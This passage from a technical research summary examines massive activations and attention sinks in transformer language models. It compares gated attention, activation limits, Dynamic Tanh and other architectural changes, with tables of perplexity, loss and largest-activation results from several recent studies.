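Other changes made the largest activations grow without improving perplexity. When the researchers trained models to predict only tokens with at least 1,024 tokens before them, the largest activation reached 42,365 and perplexity stayed at 10.1. The largest activation thus ranged from 92 to more than 42,000 among models with nearly equal perplexity.

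### Gates in place of attention sinks

A gate gives an attention head a direct way to reduce its output. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants and got the best results by multiplying each head's output Y by numbers between 0 and 1:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here X is the normalized hidden state, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 switches off the output at that token. Without a gate, a head can get a similar effect by giving most of its attention to a sink with a tiny value vector.

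Sun, Canziani and colleagues added gates to their 7-billion-parameter model. Some gates depended on the current hidden state, while others were fixed after training or depended only on a token's position or identity.

| Gate | Perplexity | Heads with an attention sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Hidden state, one gate per coordinate | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
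| Hidden state, one gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Hidden state, one gate for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed, one gate per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Token position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Token identity | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

The gates that responded to the hidden state separately in each head nearly eliminated sinks and reduced the largest activation by about 95%, while the fixed gates left most sinks in place. This fits the earlier result that adding a constant to the attention output failed. The massive activations may be nearly constant, but a head can use them to vary how much it takes from the other tokens. The model seems to need this control, which a gate can also provide.

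### Do models need the same effect by other means?

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that training needs large values unless another mechanism has the same effect. They call this effect "outlier-driven rescaling", in which an extreme score or activation makes a normalization step shrink the other values. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens, and in some of them they limited the size of every activation.

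| Model | Largest activation | Final loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Limit of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Limit of 100 | – | Training failed |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, limit of 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |

Language modelling does not need large values, although the standard design needs them to train well under these settings. The model with a limit of 100 failed to train, but a model with gated attention and a limit of 10 trained successfully and finished with a slightly lower loss than the standard model.

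The gated model's largest activation still reached 2,800 without a limit, but mainly because of outlier features. The researchers report that gating reduces massive activations and attention sinks. In all of these training experiments, the size of the largest activation alone doesn't show whether it is a massive activation or an outlier feature.

Dynamic Tanh raised the loss by about 0.25 nat for Qiu, Huang and colleagues but slightly improved perplexity for Sun, Canziani and colleagues. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may explain the difference. Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0043, but Dynamic Tanh without gates trained successfully only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their standard model at 0.0003, a rate at which Dynamic Tanh could probably train too. If the learning rate is the explanation, the main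 drawback of Dynamic Tanh is that it rules out higher rates. Adding gates to both attention and Dynamic Tanh reduced the gap in loss to 0.018 nat.

### When training rebuilds the large values

Some changes fail to remove large values because the model develops them in another way. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) treats this as evidence that the values have a function. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratch stream that each step could overwrite and a protected stream that supplied the final predictions. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, the protected stream still developed a coordinate that was especially large at the first token. It should not have done so if large values arose only because one stream had to serve both purposes.

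This shows that training tends to produce such values, but it doesn't show that models need them. In the same study, normalizing the queries and keys greatly reduced the large coordinate, while perplexity stayed about the same. The values may not be massive activations, because in the standard 290-million-parameter model the largest coordinate's average magnitude was only 28 times the median and was no larger at the first token than elsewhere.

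In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) explain why large values persist once they form. They found that the matrices that read the residual stream give little weight to the coordinates with large values, while the matrices that write to the stream can still add to those coordinates. Later steps therefore receive little information they could use to correct the values.

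The researchers then trained versions of a 1.28-billion-parameter model in which one set of reading matrices could not ignore any coordinate. Constraining the value matrices this way lowered the largest activation only from 2,270 to about 2,100, because other matrices still ignored the large coordinates. Freezing the two input matrices of every feed-forward step at random values lowered it to 681. Perplexity also improved, from 14.21 to 13.67, but freezing so many weights changes much more than the massive activations.

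They also calculated how the next training step would change the finished standard model. That step would make the massive activations larger, mostly because of running averages that the training algorithm keeps from earlier steps and much less because of the newest batch of text. Large values can therefore keep growing even when the current text does little to increase them.

### Is "indispensable" the right word?

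Sun and colleagues' description of massive activations as "indispensable bias terms in LLMs" fits LLaMA2-7B after training but is too strong as a general claim. Their own GPT-2 experiment is a counterexample, and zeroing massive activations is nearly harmless in several trained models that have them.

Some capable released models also work without massive activations. According to Qiu, Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned attention sinks and no massive activations. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has gated attention, and its largest activation was 38.5. These models differ from others in many ways, so comparing them can't show how much removing massive activations hurts performance.

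### Equal perplexity and unequal task scores

Equal perplexity doesn't show that a change is harmless, because models with similar perplexity can perform differently on tasks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report only perplexity, rounded to one decimal place. Near a perplexity of 10, a difference of 0.1 is about 0.01 nat of loss, and smaller differences can matter. For example, Qiu, Huang and colleagues added gates after each normalization step to models that already had gated attention. This lowered the loss of a small hybrid model by only 0.003 nat, but it raised the average accuracy of two larger hybrid models on 11 tests by 1.4 and 2.1 points.

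The lower HellaSwag scores with explicit biases are a reason for caution. The 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 2.2 points lower with them on about 10,000 questions, a drop too large to blame on the choice of questions. But each score comes from one training run, and another run with different random starting weights might narrow the gap. The model with explicit biases still had very large activations, so their absence can't explain its lower score.

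Studies of the other methods found little sign that they made models worse. Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, with and without gated attention. The gate lowered perplexity from 6.18 to 6.13 and raised all six task scores. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 59.1% to 59.6%. They also tested sandwich normalization in a deeper model trained on 400 billion tokens. At twice the standard model's usual learning rate, the sandwich model had almost the same perplexity as the standard model at its usual rate, and none of its six task scores was more than 0.14 points lower.
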